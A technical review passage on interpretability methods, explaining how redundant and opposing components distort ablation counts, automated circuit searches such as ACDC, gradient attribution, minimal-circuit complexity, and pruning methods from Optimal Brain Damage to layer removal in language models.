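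These results justify leaving diffuse opposition off a list of the components that promote an answer, but they give less reason to treat it as irrelevant to the prediction. If opposing contributions are 20 times the net total, positive ones must be 21 times it, so the 53 components supply only about 4% of the total positive contribution. Opposition offsets the other 96%, and a modest change in that opposition could outweigh everything the 53 contribute.

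Opposition can also be concentrated in a single component. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the total effect on the true-or-false task is 18.8, Ahmad and colleagues found one neuron that contributes −5.7. Oskin's ablations also suggest that opposing components matter. Removing the top contributors reduced the result by only about half the sum of their contributions, and a drop in opposition is one known way for the remaining components to make up the difference. The signed count of 53 covers the components that carry the net result, but it can't predict what an ablation will do, because that depends partly on components the count leaves out.

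### A search for backups that found almost none

Some behaviours seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how four models, from GPT-2 small to two with about four billion parameters, choose between living and non-living continuations. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. The score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred inanimate nouns.

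In each model, a gradient-based search found a circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. After that circuit's connections were deleted, the best replacement found in the rest of the model reproduced 0.04% of the difference in GPT-2 small and even less in the other three models. When only the 20 most important connections were deleted, the best replacement reproduced between 1.6% and 5.6%.

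The result contrasts with the IOI task, where GPT-2 small keeps 89% of its logit difference without its three name movers. But the animacy experiment removed large circuits, with between 3,188 and 42,230 connections, rather than three heads. These circuits relied heavily on the first MLP layer, and the connection from the input to that layer was among the most important. Any backup for a later step would probably need the same early information, so deleting the early connections would disable the backup too.

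Another result in the paper supports this reading. Ablating the 20 most important connections while the rest of the model ran normally left only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference. The whole remaining network could hardly do the task, so no search within it could have found a good replacement. Ablating other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left at least 58% in every case. The top 20 therefore look like a bottleneck that the model can't bypass.

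Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed a backup spread over many connections, or one that appears only with a different metric or set of prompts. Removing only the late MLP layers that write the preference into the logits, while leaving the early connections in place, would more closely match the experiment that revealed the IOI backups.

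## What masking does to searches over components

Testing every group of components is infeasible, so researchers use search procedures that ablate a small selection and use each result to decide what to keep, discard or test next. Masking can do more harm in a search than in a single measurement, because the search usually doesn't retest a component it discards early.

### Four search procedures

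Each procedure uses a threshold, and treats any smaller effect as no effect.

**One-at-a-time ranking**

1. Ablate each component alone in the intact network.
2. Sort the components by single effect and list those that reach the threshold.

**Greedy addition to the ablated set**

1. Start with nothing ablated.
2. Try each remaining component in turn, and add the one that lowers the output most to the ablated set.
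3. Stop when the best addition lowers the output by less than the threshold. List the ablated set.

**Backward elimination**

1. Start with the whole network and put its components in some order.
2. Remove the next component. If the output falls by less than the threshold, leave the component out for good. Otherwise put it back.
3. After the last component, list those that remain.

**Pool testing**

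1. Ablate a whole pool of components together.
2. If the effect is below the threshold, discard the pool. Otherwise split it and ablate each half separately, with the rest of the network intact.
3. Keep splitting until the pools have one member. List the single components that reach the threshold.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, ranking and backward elimination each take 144 ablations. Greedy addition takes 144 to choose the first head, 143 to choose the second, and 1,395 in total to choose ten. Pool testing takes the fewest ablations when few heads matter, since it can find a single head in fewer than 20.

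### What the searches find in the small examples

The table shows how many units each procedure lists in the four small networks from earlier sections, with a threshold of 1.

| Procedure | Floor example | Ceiling example | Duplicate pair | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Units that contribute* | *3* | *3* | *2* | *2* |
| One-at-a-time ranking | 3 | 1 (unit a) | 0 | 1 (the unit that adds 5) |
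| Greedy addition | 1 (unit a) | 3 | 0 | 1 (the unit that adds 5) |
| Backward elimination | 3 | 1 (unit a) | 1 (whichever it tests last) | 1 (the unit that adds 5) |
| Pool testing | 3 | 1 (unit a) | 0 | 0 |

Ranking and greedy addition make opposite errors. Greedy addition ablates unit a first in both examples, after which b and c have no effect in the floor example but an effect of 4 each in the ceiling example. Ranking tests b and c only with a in place, when they have an effect in the floor example but none in the ceiling example. Someone who gets a count of 1 from only one of these procedures can't tell whether the network has one cause or three.

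When two units are duplicates, backward elimination deletes whichever it tests first, because the other still supplies the full output. It must then keep the other, so the order of testing determines which one appears on the list.

Pool testing finds an effect of 8 when it ablates the duplicates together, but after splitting them it finds 0 for each, so it returns an empty list. The cancelling pair has a joint effect of 0, so pool testing never splits it, although ablating either unit alone would move the output by 5. Pool testing can be faster than ranking, but it can never list a component that ranking would miss, because its last test of any component is a single ablation in the intact network.

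The results for the cancelling pair depend on the metric. The table counts only decreases in the output. If the researcher instead measures the distance from the intact output in either direction, ranking and backward elimination list both units. Greedy addition still lists only one, because ablating the second unit as well returns the output to its intact value.

### Backward elimination in ACDC

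The best-known automated search of this kind is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It removes connections between components instead of whole components. Starting at the output and working back towards the input, it replaces what each connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the connection for good if

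D(M, H_new) − D(M, H) < τ

where H is what remains of the network so far, H_new is H without the connection, D is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced network, and τ is the threshold. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

By default, ACDC tests connections from later layers first. If two duplicates in different layers fed the same component, it would delete the later one and keep the earlier one. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting and report that it changed the results in one of their experiments.

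The threshold makes a larger difference. On the IOI task with τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but missed both negative name movers. With τ at 0.00398, it kept 443 connections and found the negative name movers, along with heads that nobody had linked to the task, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues regard these additional heads as extraneous. Some may be, but the hand-made circuit is known to be incomplete, so a head's absence from it is weak evidence that the head does nothing.

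When ACDC used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. Deleting a head that opposes the right answer raises the logit difference, so the search counts the deletion as an improvement. The search deletes the subtracting unit of the cancelling pair for the same reason.

A search that tries to match the full model's logit difference, instead of maximising it, can also delete an important component because of earlier deletions. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the output, ten others subtract 0.5 each, and the search deletes a unit if this moves the output less than 1 further from its intact value. If it tests the ten small units first, it deletes them all, and the output rises by 5. Deleting the large unit then returns the output to its intact value, so the search deletes that too and lists nothing. If it tests the large unit first, it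 keeps it. Conmy and colleagues saw this kind of drift in an early version of ACDC. During a single run on the IOI task, the remaining network's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, sometimes below the full model's value and sometimes above it. Whenever it was too high, the search discarded components it would otherwise have kept.

### Small circuits leave out duplicates by design

Losing one of two duplicates is an error only if the search is meant to list every cause. Most circuit searches look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the behaviour, and that set needs only one of the duplicates. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for their logic gates. The smallest faithful circuit contains every connection into an AND or ADDER gate, but only one connection into each OR gate, and any one will do. By contrast, the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour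 contains every connection into an OR gate but only one into each AND gate.

Checks on finished circuits often also penalize duplicate components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which looks for circuits in a transformer that fits equations to data, removes a circuit's components one at a time and calls the circuit minimal only if every removal lowers performance by at least a set amount. A circuit that correctly included two duplicates would fail this test, because when either was removed the other would make up for it.

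*LAWFUL* (2026) builds its circuits in the other direction. Its algorithm starts with nothing, adds whichever component helps most until the circuit recovers a chosen share of the model's score, and then prunes the result. This is also greedy addition, but it adds components to the set to keep, not the set to ablate. With a target of 90% of the score, it would list three units in the floor example, one in the ceiling example and one of the duplicates, the same as backward elimination. The algorithm prunes in several random orders and keeps the smallest circuit, but this would not reveal the second duplicate, because that unit never enters the set to be pruned. A fixed order determines which of the two tied units is added first, and the search stops adding once that unit has met the target.

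### When a search stops

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* uses greedy addition to look for heads that copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. At each step, the search adds the head whose ablation most lowers the log-probability of the right answer, given the heads already ablated. It stops when the next head adds less than 5% of the first head's effect, or after ten heads. The paper uses this search to cross-check a list of heads found by ablating each head on its own.

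A rule like this is safe if the effect of ablation is *submodular*, meaning that a component's conditional effect can only shrink as more components are ablated. Then if no remaining head adds much now, none will add much later, so little is lost by stopping the search. The floor example has this property, although stopping there still leaves b and c off the list of causes. The ceiling example and the duplicate pair lack it, because ablating one unit increases the effect of another.

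A search that adds components one at a time can easily stop too early when each ablation has a larger effect than the last. In the earlier example of five identical heads that each add 3 to a logit difference, the first ablation lowers the probability of the right answer by only 0.006, while the third lowers it by 0.612. A search that required a drop of at least 0.05 at each step would stop before adding any heads.

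A threshold set relative to the first effect avoids that failure, but it makes the search's treatment of every other component depend on the strongest one. Suppose the threshold is 5% of the first effect, effects add up, and twenty heads have an effect of 0.4 each. If the strongest head in the model has an effect of 2, the cutoff is 0.1 and the search keeps adding the small heads until it reaches its limit of ten. If the strongest head has an effect of 10, the cutoff is 0.5 and the search stops after one head. It then misses twenty heads with a combined effect of 8, even though the strongest head doesn't interact with them.

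The relative rule finds both duplicates only when nothing else is present. In that case, the first duplicate has an effect of 0, so the cutoff is 0, and the search continues and finds the second. If the network also has an unrelated unit with an effect of 2, that unit comes first and sets the cutoff at 0.1. Ablating either duplicate alone has an effect below this cutoff, so the search stops without listing either.

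The set of candidates also restricts the search. The five models in the paper have between 128 and 1,152 heads, and the greedy search considers only the 30 with the largest effects when ablated alone. The paper points out that the greedy search can credit a head that single ablations miss because of redundancy. This is true for a head with at least a modest effect when ablated alone, but a head whose duplicate completely masks its effect is unlikely to be among the 30.

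In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) study models of tabular data, removing groups of input features in order of their individual effects until the prediction changes. They do not assume that the effects are submodular, and they describe the number of groups removed as a property of their procedure, not as the smallest number that could change the prediction.

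### A faster search that counts too many

The errors so far have mostly made counts too low, but Oskin documents a search that makes them too high. Oskin removed one more top contributor at a time until the predicted token changed, which took 13 components for a typical prediction.

Bisection could find the smallest number of top components that must be removed to change the token. With 53 components, a researcher would first remove the top 26. If the token changes, the number is 26 or lower, and if not, it is higher. Repeating this takes about six ablations instead of up to 53. But it works only if the token, once changed, stays changed as more components are removed, a property called *monotonicity*. Oskin checked for it by removing every possible number of top components.

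| Model | Predictions that some removal changed | Share that were monotonic | Share where bisection found the shortest length | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 25 | 72% | 84% | 4 components |
| Same design with sigmoid neurons | 37 | 89% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | 31 | 84% | 94% | 16 components |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29 | 83% | 90% | 25 components |

Monotonicity failed on 11% to 28% of predictions, depending on the model. In those cases, removing more components brought back a token that a smaller removal had changed. Bisection gave the wrong length less often, in 9 of the 122 predictions, and the wrong lengths were always too long. Bisection returns only a length that it has tested and found to change the token, so its result can't be shorter than the shortest length that does.

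Removing a larger set of components can undo the effect of removing a smaller one. Suppose the correct token leads by 4, component a adds 5 to the lead, and component b adds 3 but also activates a later component that subtracts 5. Removing a leaves a lead of −1, so the token changes. Removing b as well takes away its 3 but also the later component's −5, which brings the lead back to 1 and restores the token. Oskin similarly suggests that the components share many of their inputs, so removing some changes what the others compute, and each larger removal tests a differently altered network.

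Each model has only 25 to 37 usable predictions, so the exact rates are uncertain. But even a few errors of 16 or 25 components are serious when the typical answer is around a dozen. They are also easy to miss, because so few errors barely change the median.

### Why keeping more sometimes preserved less

The opposite test keeps a set of components and ablates everything else. A simple search using this test adds components until the set is sufficient. This search also assumes monotonicity, because it would fail if adding components could make a sufficient set insufficient.

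Oskin tested this on graphs of the components that feed a prediction. Each graph starts with the components that carry 90% of the prediction, adds the components that supply most of their input, then the suppliers of those, and so on. Changing the cutoff for "most" changes the size of the graph. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping either 154 or 282 components preserved the predicted token in 12% of cases, keeping 588 never preserved it, and keeping 1,724 preserved it in 38%. In GPT-2 small and Oskin's main model, results rose and then fell as the graph grew.

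Oskin's explanation is that keeping only a small set of components puts the model in a very unnatural state, because nearly everything else is missing. The state depends on which components remain, and adding a few can make it more unnatural. For instance, an added component may write a strong signal that the missing components would normally offset. Removing a small set from an otherwise intact model is a much milder change.

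A failed sufficiency test is therefore weak evidence against a set, and a search that grows a set until it works may never finish. When Oskin's searches for sufficient sets failed, the sets had grown to 489 components on average and as many as 962, whereas the successful searches ended with a median of eight.

Small samples can be misleading here too. In a test on 150 predictions, the graph of suppliers preserved the token in 60% of cases, and a set of top contributors of the same size did so in 65%. An earlier test on only 28 predictions had given 54% and 32%, which made tracing the inputs seem to help.

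### Searching with gradients

Even one ablation per component is expensive when a model has thousands of heads or millions of neurons. Many searches therefore estimate the effects from a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a component's activation changes slightly. In *attribution patching*, the estimate is

estimated change = (c(x′) − c(x)) · ∂F/∂c

where c(x) is the component's activation on the clean prompt, c(x′) is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and ∂F/∂c is the gradient of the metric in the clean run. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together, give an estimate for every component.

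The gradient estimate extends a straight line from the intact network, so it is exact if the response is linear. In the floor example, it gives effects of 10, 4 and 4, which match the true single effects. In the ceiling example, the three units supply 18 and the output stops at 10, so a slight change to any of them has no effect and all three estimates are 0. The gradient therefore misses unit a, which single ablation found with an effect of 2. Both duplicates also have a gradient of 0, so a gradient search misses components that single ablation misses, as well as some that single ablation finds.

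A softer ceiling makes the gradient estimate too small instead of zero. In the example with five identical heads, ablating one head lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.0064, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0010. The gradient of the logit difference correctly predicts a fall of 3 in that metric, so the choice of metric matters even more for gradients than for ablations.

Gradient methods sometimes did better than ACDC in practice. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older pruning score that is equivalent to the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate. They compared it with ACDC on recovering the hand-made IOI circuit, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 and the gradient method 0.79. With the logit difference, ACDC scored 0.59 and the gradient method 0.84. One likely reason for the reversal is that the absolute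 value keeps components that oppose the answer, whereas ACDC deletes them because that improves its metric.

These scores treat the hand-made circuits as correct. Conmy and colleagues caution that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones. A method that correctly identified a previously masked component would score lower for it.

Searches can also find a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on networks whose trained weights they had scrambled, which should contain no mechanism for the task. When the replacement value was zero, the gradient method and a method that learns which components to keep could still find subnetworks that improved the score. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

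### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Better search procedures can fix some of these errors, but finding the smallest circuit is hard in a mathematical sense. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four standards for a small circuit. They illustrate them with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

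- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Everything except v₁ cancels, so the output always equals x₂.

| Standard | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example | Tests needed for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component cannot be removed | v₁ to v₅ | About log n |
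| Locally minimal | No component can be removed alone | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components can be removed | v₂, v₄ | n, if the test is monotonic |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | v₁ | No efficient general method known |

Units v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing both leaves the output correct, but removing only one changes it. Backward elimination, which removes components one at a time, therefore keeps v₁, v₂ and v₃ in the circuit even though v₁ alone is enough. It can list too many components as well as too few.

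Backward elimination guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if the test for faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added. If the circuit fails without a component, every smaller circuit without that component must fail too, so the search never needs to reconsider keeping it. Oskin's results show that the usual tests on language models are not monotonic.

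Hadad and colleagues construct a test that has this property, under a technical condition on the possible activations. The circuit must match the network on every input in a continuous region, and must still match it when the rest of the network takes any values that inputs in this region can produce. Software has to prove that the circuit meets both requirements, which is feasible only for small networks. For an image classifier, finding a circuit proven to meet only the first requirement took about 50 minutes, while a search that checked sampled inputs took 0.2 seconds.

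Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, as v₂ and v₄ show. Hadad and colleagues link the smallest circuit to *blocking sets*, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the test is monotonic, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the duplicate pair, the only blocking set is the pair itself, so the smallest circuit contains one duplicate. The blocking set includes both, so it is the better record of what the output depends on.

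Finding a smallest set of this kind is a classic NP-complete problem. No known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, although existing software often works in practice.

- **Groups of neurons.** Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe finding groups by ablating all combinations as NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. They list several shortcuts, such as leaving out one neuron at a time or clustering similar neurons first, and warn that all of them can make search errors.
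- **Input features.** *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that even an approximate answer is hard to find. The task is to find the fewest input features that are enough to fix a classifier's answer. For n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest. With 10,000 features, √n is 100.
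- **Biological circuits.** Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, prove that finding the neurons vital to a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder still. The proof relies on the difficulty of simulating circuits with feedback loops. A single run of a transformer is cheap, so the result does not carry over directly.

These statements all concern the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to search, but a fast search can stop without having found the smallest circuit.

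### Group testing and software debugging

*Timed Automata Robustness Analysis via Model Checking* (2021) lists several similar search problems from computer science, such as finding a minimal set of constraints that contradict one another. Each requires finding a minimal set that passes a monotonic test.

In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed pool testing, in which blood samples from army recruits would be mixed and the mixture tested for syphilis. One negative result could clear a whole group because, leaving aside errors and dilution, a mixture tests positive if at least one sample in it is positive and negative otherwise. Ablating components in groups can break both parts of this rule. Removing the duplicate pair has an effect even though neither member shows one alone. The members of the cancelling pair would each show an effect alone, but removing both together shows none.

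*Delta debugging*, a software engineering method that Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, handles the first case. It starts with a set of changes that together make a program fail and looks for a small subset responsible. It splits the changes in two and tests each half. If neither half causes the failure alone, it searches each half while keeping the changes in the other half in place. For the duplicate pair, each ablation would count as a change and an output drop of at least 1 as the failure. The method would search for a with b ablated and for b with a ablated, and would list both.

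Delta debugging would still miss the cancelling pair, because ablating both units causes no failure to investigate. The original method also assumes that if a set of changes causes a failure, adding more changes won't remove it. This kind of monotonicity failed in Oskin's tests. The method stops once it has found one sufficient set of changes, so it would list only one unit in each of the floor and ceiling examples. That is enough for a programmer looking for one bug, but not for a researcher counting the causes.

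## What masking does to pruning

Pruning permanently deletes parts of a trained network. Engineers prune to get a smaller, faster model that still performs well. Interpretability researchers prune to expose a circuit, and they need the remaining parts to work as they did in the full model.

Masking causes different problems for pruning in compression and in circuit research. In compression, components that compensate for one another each appear to matter little, so someone who trusts their individual scores removes too many and damages the model more than expected. Testing the pruned model reveals the damage. In circuit research, a pruned network may do well because the pruning removed components that opposed the behaviour, so a good test result can hide the mistake of removing them.

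### Two correlated weights

The compression error appears with as few as two weights. When training reaches a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Deleting every weight in a list w sets δ = −w, which raises the loss by about ½wᵀHw.

Let both weights be 1, let the diagonal entries of H be 1, and let the off-diagonal entry be 0.9. This can happen when a unit adds up two inputs that have a correlation of 0.9, so that they mostly rise and fall together. Then

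- removing either weight costs ½ × 1 = 0.5
- removing both costs ½ × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9.

The single effects sum to 1.0, and the interaction supplies the other 0.9. In general, the interaction between weights i and j is Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ.

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed scoring weights by the second derivative of the loss instead of assuming, as was common, that the smallest weights matter least. To reduce computation, they treated the off-diagonal entries of H as zero. Their score for weight q is therefore ½H_qq w_q², or 0.5 for each weight here and a predicted total of 1.0 for the pair.

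Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), kept the whole matrix and called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. It deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to limit the damage. The cost of deleting weight q and the best adjustment are

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq) and δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

where e_q is a list with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. In the example, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/0.19, so the first deletion costs only 0.095. The surviving weight grows from 1 to 1.9, because its input can do most of the missing input's work. Deleting the survivor then costs ½ × 1.9² = 1.805.

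| | First removal | Second removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from single scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Actual cost, survivor unchanged | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Actual cost, survivor readjusted | 0.095 | 1.805 | 1.9 |

With readjustment, removing one of two weights that do nearly the same job does almost no damage, while removing the second afterward does a lot. This reflects their redundancy more accurately, though it doesn't reduce the total damage from removing both.

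Suppose there is also a third weight of 1.1, unrelated to the other two, whose removal raises the loss by 0.605, and an engineer has to delete two of the three. Ranking the weights once selects the correlated pair, and deleting both raises the loss by 1.9. If the engineer rescores after deleting one of the pair, removing the other would now add 1.4, so the engineer deletes the unrelated weight instead, for a total increase of 1.105. If the engineer also readjusts the remaining weights, the total increase is 0.70.

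Single scores can also be too high. If the off-diagonal entry is −0.9, removing either weight alone still raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both raises it by only 0.1. The two contributions mostly cancel, as in the cancelling pair, and someone who ranks weights by their single scores would keep both.

Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR perfectly. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weight, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon left a network that still computed XOR, and no amount of retraining restored the other two. When they repeated the test from other starting points, Optimal Brain Surgeon always chose correctly and the simpler methods sometimes did. They also report that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined, so such interactions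 between weights were typical. On three small logic benchmarks, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

### Early work on attention heads

Researchers began pruning transformer heads in 2019, mostly with scores computed one head at a time. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues with showing that many heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) reports that in early studies researchers could ablate many heads, singly or in large groups, and that a layer often needed only one.

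The usual pruning score is defined using a gate on each head, set to 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is absent. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) explains that the score uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate to estimate how much the loss would rise if the gate closed. Heads with the lowest scores are pruned first. As with attribution patching, both members of the duplicate pair get a score of 0, so a pruner that follows this order will delete both.

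Voita and colleagues instead trained the gates, with a penalty for leaving them open. Because all the gates change together, the training can adjust when closing one head makes another more valuable. Neither approach shows that the surviving heads were the only ones contributing. If a model still performs well when a researcher prunes a single layer to one head, the other layers may be compensating, and pruning every layer at once could reduce performance far more.

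### Scoring once or after every removal

"Iterative pruning" can mean two procedures. The first recalculates the scores after each removal and changes nothing else. The second, which *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) describes, also retrains the network between rounds. Rescoring deals directly with masking because each new score is a conditional effect given everything already removed. Retraining also changes the surviving components, much as Optimal Brain Surgeon does.

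Most methods that remove whole layers from language models score each layer only once, according to *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026). Because such scores tend to underrate the first and last layers, engineers commonly protect the first four and the last two from removal by hand. SLEB, a greedy method, instead rescores every remaining layer after each removal.

*Two-Stage Regularization-Based Structured Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares choosing layers to remove all at once with choosing them one at a time, removing 8 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers in each case. Choosing all eight at once gave a perplexity of 9.26 and an average accuracy of 56.19%. Choosing them one at a time, with new layer weights at each step, gave 7.08 and 60.57%. The one-shot method tended to pick consecutive layers, which had little effect when removed individually but hurt performance badly when removed together.

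When the network is retrained, whether one-shot or iterative pruning works better depends on how much is removed. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) summarises a comparison on vision models and a small language model in which one-shot pruning did better at low pruning ratios and iterative pruning did better at high ones. With a fixed retraining budget, the crossover came near 80%. A fixed budget handicaps iterative pruning because each extra round leaves less retraining per round. The researchers who ran the comparison recommended one large initial cut followed by small steps.

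Methods for pruning smaller components have also begun to account for interactions. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes MLP neurons one layer at a time and readjusts the remaining weights by least squares, so each layer's pruning accounts for the damage done in earlier layers. It then removes attention heads in rounds. *SlimLLM* (2025) starts with a set of heads to prune, tries swapping each with a head initially marked to keep, and selects the combination whose output is closest to the original. Unlike SLEB, this procedure can reverse an earlier choice, but it compares outputs within a layer, so it can miss duplicates in different layers.

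### Every combination of layers

Most pruning studies can show only that one heuristic beats another, because nobody knows the best possible choice. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found it by brute force in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They divided four models into groups of two layers, 14 to 20 per model, and tested every way of removing up to six groups (up to four in the largest model), for a total of about 53,000 pruned models.

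They then split the damage into single effects and interactions, using the same formula as for I(T) above. In Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between a set's joint effect and the sum of its single effects averaged 21% of the joint effect when they removed two groups and 50% when they removed six. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap rose from 7% to 25%. Scores for single groups therefore become less reliable as more groups are pruned.

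The interactions had two patterns. Three to five groups in each model were critical, meaning that removing just one of them more than doubled perplexity. Pairs of critical groups had large negative interactions because, as in the floor example, a model that has already failed can't get much worse. Among the remaining groups, removing two nearby groups did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This extra damage shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers.

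One-shot scoring does badly because the groups with the lowest single effects tend to sit next to one another, where removing them together does the most extra damage. With four groups removed, the one-shot choice had a perplexity 33% above the best possible in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. SLEB, a greedy search, found the exact optimum in 13 of 20 cases. In three of its seven misses, removing a neighboring group in place of one it chose would have given the optimum, but SLEB can't restore a group it has already deleted.

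Adding pairwise interactions to the scores can make the choice of what to prune much worse. Su and colleagues predicted the damage from removing larger sets using only single effects and pairs, and the sets that looked best were between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the true optimum. The floor causes this error. Suppose three critical groups each raise the loss by 10 when removed, and removing any two or all three also raises it by 10. The single effects sum to 30 and each of the three pairs has an interaction of −10, so the predicted increase from removing all three is 0 instead of 10. Leaving the critical groups out of the search avoids this particular failure.

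It is less clear why neighbouring layers interact. Su and colleagues replaced the removed groups with their average updates, and the interactions remained, so an unnatural residual stream isn't the main cause. The logit changes weren't additive either, so the metric alone can't explain the interactions. The effect also didn't track how much of the missing update later layers restored, so ordinary self-repair explains little of it. Similarity between the functions of nearby layers helped predict the interactions in two of the four models, but only weakly or not at all in the others.

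### How repair changes the choice

Engineers often repair a model after removing layers. One method, ReplaceMe, fits a linear map that approximates the removed run of layers and folds the map into the weights of the layer before them. Like the readjustment in Optimal Brain Surgeon, this lets the remaining components compensate for some of the loss, and it changes which components can be removed with the least damage.

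Without repair, the best way to remove four or more groups was always to split them into two or three separate runs, and removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. With repair, the best choice was one block, or one block and another run. A single map can account for interactions among neighbouring layers but not between separate runs, because each map is built for a network that is otherwise intact.

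In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing which layers to prune without allowing for repair gives a worse model after repair. The intact model has a perplexity of 13.7. When 12 of its 32 layers are removed, the set chosen for the lowest perplexity without repair gives 84.2, which repair reduces to 44.1. The set chosen for the lowest perplexity after repair gives 35.1. Whether a layer is expendable depends on what the engineer will do after removing it, so a single importance score isn't enough to decide which layers to remove.

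Su and colleagues then built a greedy search that repairs every candidate before scoring it. The table compares its perplexity with that of two older methods when each removes about three eighths of the layers. ShortGPT scores layers once, by how similar each layer's output is to its input. All the pruned models received the same kind of repair at the end.

| Model | Layers removed | Intact | ShortGPT, scored once | SLEB, rescored | Rescored with repair |
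|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 28 | 26.5 | 130.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13 of 34 | 32.0 | 87.2 | 69.1 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 94.0 | 37.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 of 40 | 15.0 | 266.4 | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24 of 64 | 10.1 | 42.4 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

ShortGPT and SLEB differ in both the score they use and how often they compute it, so the table exaggerates the benefit of rescoring. In a cleaner comparison, Su and colleagues used the same repaired loss and varied only the procedure. Scoring once gave a perplexity 21% higher on average than rescoring, and 73% higher in the worst case. But it needed only 34 test models instead of 303, so it may be a reasonable choice for light pruning.

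Recomputing scores after each removal doesn't make up for a poor choice of score. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, pruned a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B separately for each of eight benchmarks, recomputing every score after each removal. The intact model averaged 70.0%. Choosing layers by how little their removal reduced accuracy on the benchmark's training questions left 67.5%, while choosing them by the similarity of their input and output left 59.5%. In another model, OLMo, removing layer 16 reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets, even though that layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream. A small change can have a large effect if later layers amplify it.

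### Circuits that the pruning creates

Circuit researchers face a different problem, because their pruning method can exploit the interactions between components. The main test case is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, each component should be easier to understand.

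They then pruned the models for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Their components, which they call nodes, include single neurons, attention channels, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. Each node has a switch, and an optimiser adjusts all the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ sets the price of keeping a node. A node that is switched off stays at its average value over the training data. For the quotation task, 12 nodes and 9 connections were enough for almost perfect performance. On average, circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with a similar training loss.

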